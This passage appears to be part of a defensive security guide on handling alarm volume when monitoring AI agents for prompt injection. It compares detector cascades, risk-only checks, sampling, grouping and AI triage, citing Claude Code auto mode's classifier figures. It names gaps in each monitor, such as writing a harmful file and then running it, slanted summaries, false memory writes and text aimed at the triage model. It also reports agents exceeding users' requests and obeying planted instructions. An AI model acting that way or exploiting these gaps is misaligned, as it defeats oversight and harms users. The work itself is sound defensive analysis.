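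Rules that companies designed around human behaviour also work less well for agents, because an agent working through a mailbox could exceed the playbook's threshold of 50 events an hour within minutes.

### Ways to cut the number of alarms

Companies have several ways to reduce this workload, and each creates its own blind spot:

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap filter before an expensive judge | Running two systems | Attacks that the cheap filter passes |
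| Checking only risky actions | Deciding in advance which actions are risky | Slanted answers and harm through "safe" tools |
| Reading a random sample | Analysts' time | Almost every individual attack |
| Grouping alarms | Keeping records that link events | Attacks that resemble a familiar false alarm |
| AI triage | A capable model for every alarm | Real alarms that the model closes |

### Cheap filters before expensive judges

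Detectors differ enormously in speed. Szczepaniak and colleagues timed four of them on a laptop, mostly on short texts. AgentWatcher's time comes from its developers' test on a data-centre chip, so only the rough sizes are comparable:

| Detector | Time per check | Time for 2 million checks, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| DeFuse | 1.16 milliseconds | 39 minutes |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 31 milliseconds | 17 hours |
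| PIGuard | 43 milliseconds | 24 hours |
| PIShield, which reads a model's activations | 139 milliseconds | 3.2 days |
| AgentWatcher | 8.2 seconds | 190 days |

Running AgentWatcher on every event would keep 190 chips busy. If a lightweight filter passed it only the most suspicious 5%, ten would be enough. The operator should set the filter's threshold much lower than for a detector working alone. This causes more false alarms, but each one takes a few seconds of computing and no human time, whereas an attack the filter misses never reaches AgentWatcher.

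Anthropic uses this arrangement in Claude Code, its coding agent, which normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see too many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. According to samsen-knowledge, a collection of technical notes, the classifier first gives a fast yes-or-no answer on a proposed action and reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

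On 10,000 real tool calls, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the quick check alone and 0.4% for the two stages together, according to gu-log (2026), a technology blog. The slower stage therefore cleared about 95% of the quick check's false alarms. It also cleared some real problems, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. The two stages together missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, which are closer to what an injection would cause.

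At 2 million tool calls a day, these rates would send 170,000 harmless calls to the slower stage and wrongly block 8,000. That is far fewer than blocking all 170,000, but still too many for people to review.

Two detection stages help most when they make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, two detectors with a 1% false-positive rate would have a combined rate of 0.01%, or 200 false alarms a day on 2 million texts. But two small classifiers trained on similar data will probably both wrongly flag the same security newsletter. A judge that is also given the user's request and the sender is more likely to correct the filter's mistakes.

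### Checking only risky actions

Most of what an agent does is easy to undo or can't directly harm anyone. Auto mode skips the classifier for tools on a safe list and for edits to project files, which a programmer can revert. It checks all other actions in full. An attacker might have the agent write a harmful program to a file, which needs no check, and then run it. gu-log reports that the classifier examines the file's contents when the agent tries to run it.

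Suppose 20,000 of the 2 million daily events at Dana's company are risky actions, such as payments and outgoing mail. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the check would raise 80 false alarms a day, which one analyst could review in about seven hours at five minutes each. The actual false-positive rate might be higher, because risky actions are harder to judge than an average tool call.

The check would also raise fewer real alarms, since an injection that the model ignores never leads to an action. In controlled tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models asked to summarise web pages followed the planted instructions in 0.6% to 4.2% of trials, depending on the type of model. Most of the 20 daily injections might therefore cause no alarm. This would help analysts, because an attempted payment deserves much more attention than a sentence the assistant ignored. But the company would lose its record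 of failed attempts unless it logged the text detector's verdicts without alerting anyone.

Like any check on tool calls, this method misses slanted summaries. A memory write may also look safe, so the company's list would have to include changes to payment details.

### Sampling and grouping

Analysts who read a random sample of events catch few attacks, even if they sample only from the alarms. In the invented case, a random sample of 200 of the day's alarms would have only about a 15% chance of including a real attack.

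A sample is much better for finding out why the detector is wrong. Suppose that 60 of those 200 alarms come from the same weekly security newsletter. Excluding it would remove almost a third of the company's false alarms, but would also expose the company to anyone who could alter the newsletter or imitate it well enough to match the exclusion. The rule should therefore check the sender and the exact template.

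Grouping saves analysts time when false alarms repeat. If the 20,000 alarms came from 300 templates, an analyst could judge each template once.

Grouping alarms by task helps little. Suppose the 2 million texts belong to 100,000 tasks with 20 texts each. If false alarms occur at random, they will affect about 18,200 tasks, hardly fewer than the 20,000 original alarms. The company could investigate only tasks with two or more alarms, which would leave about 1,700. But a task with one injected text would qualify only 14% of the time, and usually because of a false alarm on another text.

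Combining different kinds of evidence works better. If 5% of tasks send something outside the company, only about 900 of the 18,200 would have both a flagged text and an outgoing message. A rule that requires both would still catch an injection that made the agent send out data, as long as the detector flagged its text. It would miss attacks that the text detector missed and attacks that stayed inside the company, such as planting a false memory.

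### AI triage

A capable model can investigate alarms before a person does. It could read the flagged text, the user's request and the agent's next actions, then close alarms that are clearly false. Google used a similar process when it searched the web for prompt injections. Most of its pattern matches were research papers and educational articles about prompt injection, so Google used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fit naturally on its page, and people then reviewed the results.

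If triage worked as well as the slower stage of auto mode, it would reduce 20,000 false alarms to about 940 and keep 14 of the 16 real ones. Precision would rise from 0.08% to 1.5%. At five minutes per alarm, the company would need ten analysts instead of 200. These figures come from a different task, so they give only a rough idea of what is possible.

The model could rank alarms instead of closing them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic similarly describes using a model to grade the harm in each session that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The scale ran from 0, for something easy to reverse in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a working database scored 7. An analyst with time for 100 alarms could start with the highest-ranked ones, and the rest would remain available if a supplier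 complained later.

Unlike people, a model doesn't get tired. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked actions at the same rate regardless of session length. But an attacker can write text aimed at the triage model as well as the assistant. Auto mode's classifier avoids some of this risk because it receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, not the agent's reasoning, which might contain a persuasive excuse. A triage model that checks emails for injections has to read them, so it remains exposed to text written to influence it.

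The alarms that triage closes also need some checking. In the example, only two of about 19,000 closed alarms would be real, so testing with planted injections would again be more informative than checking a random sample.
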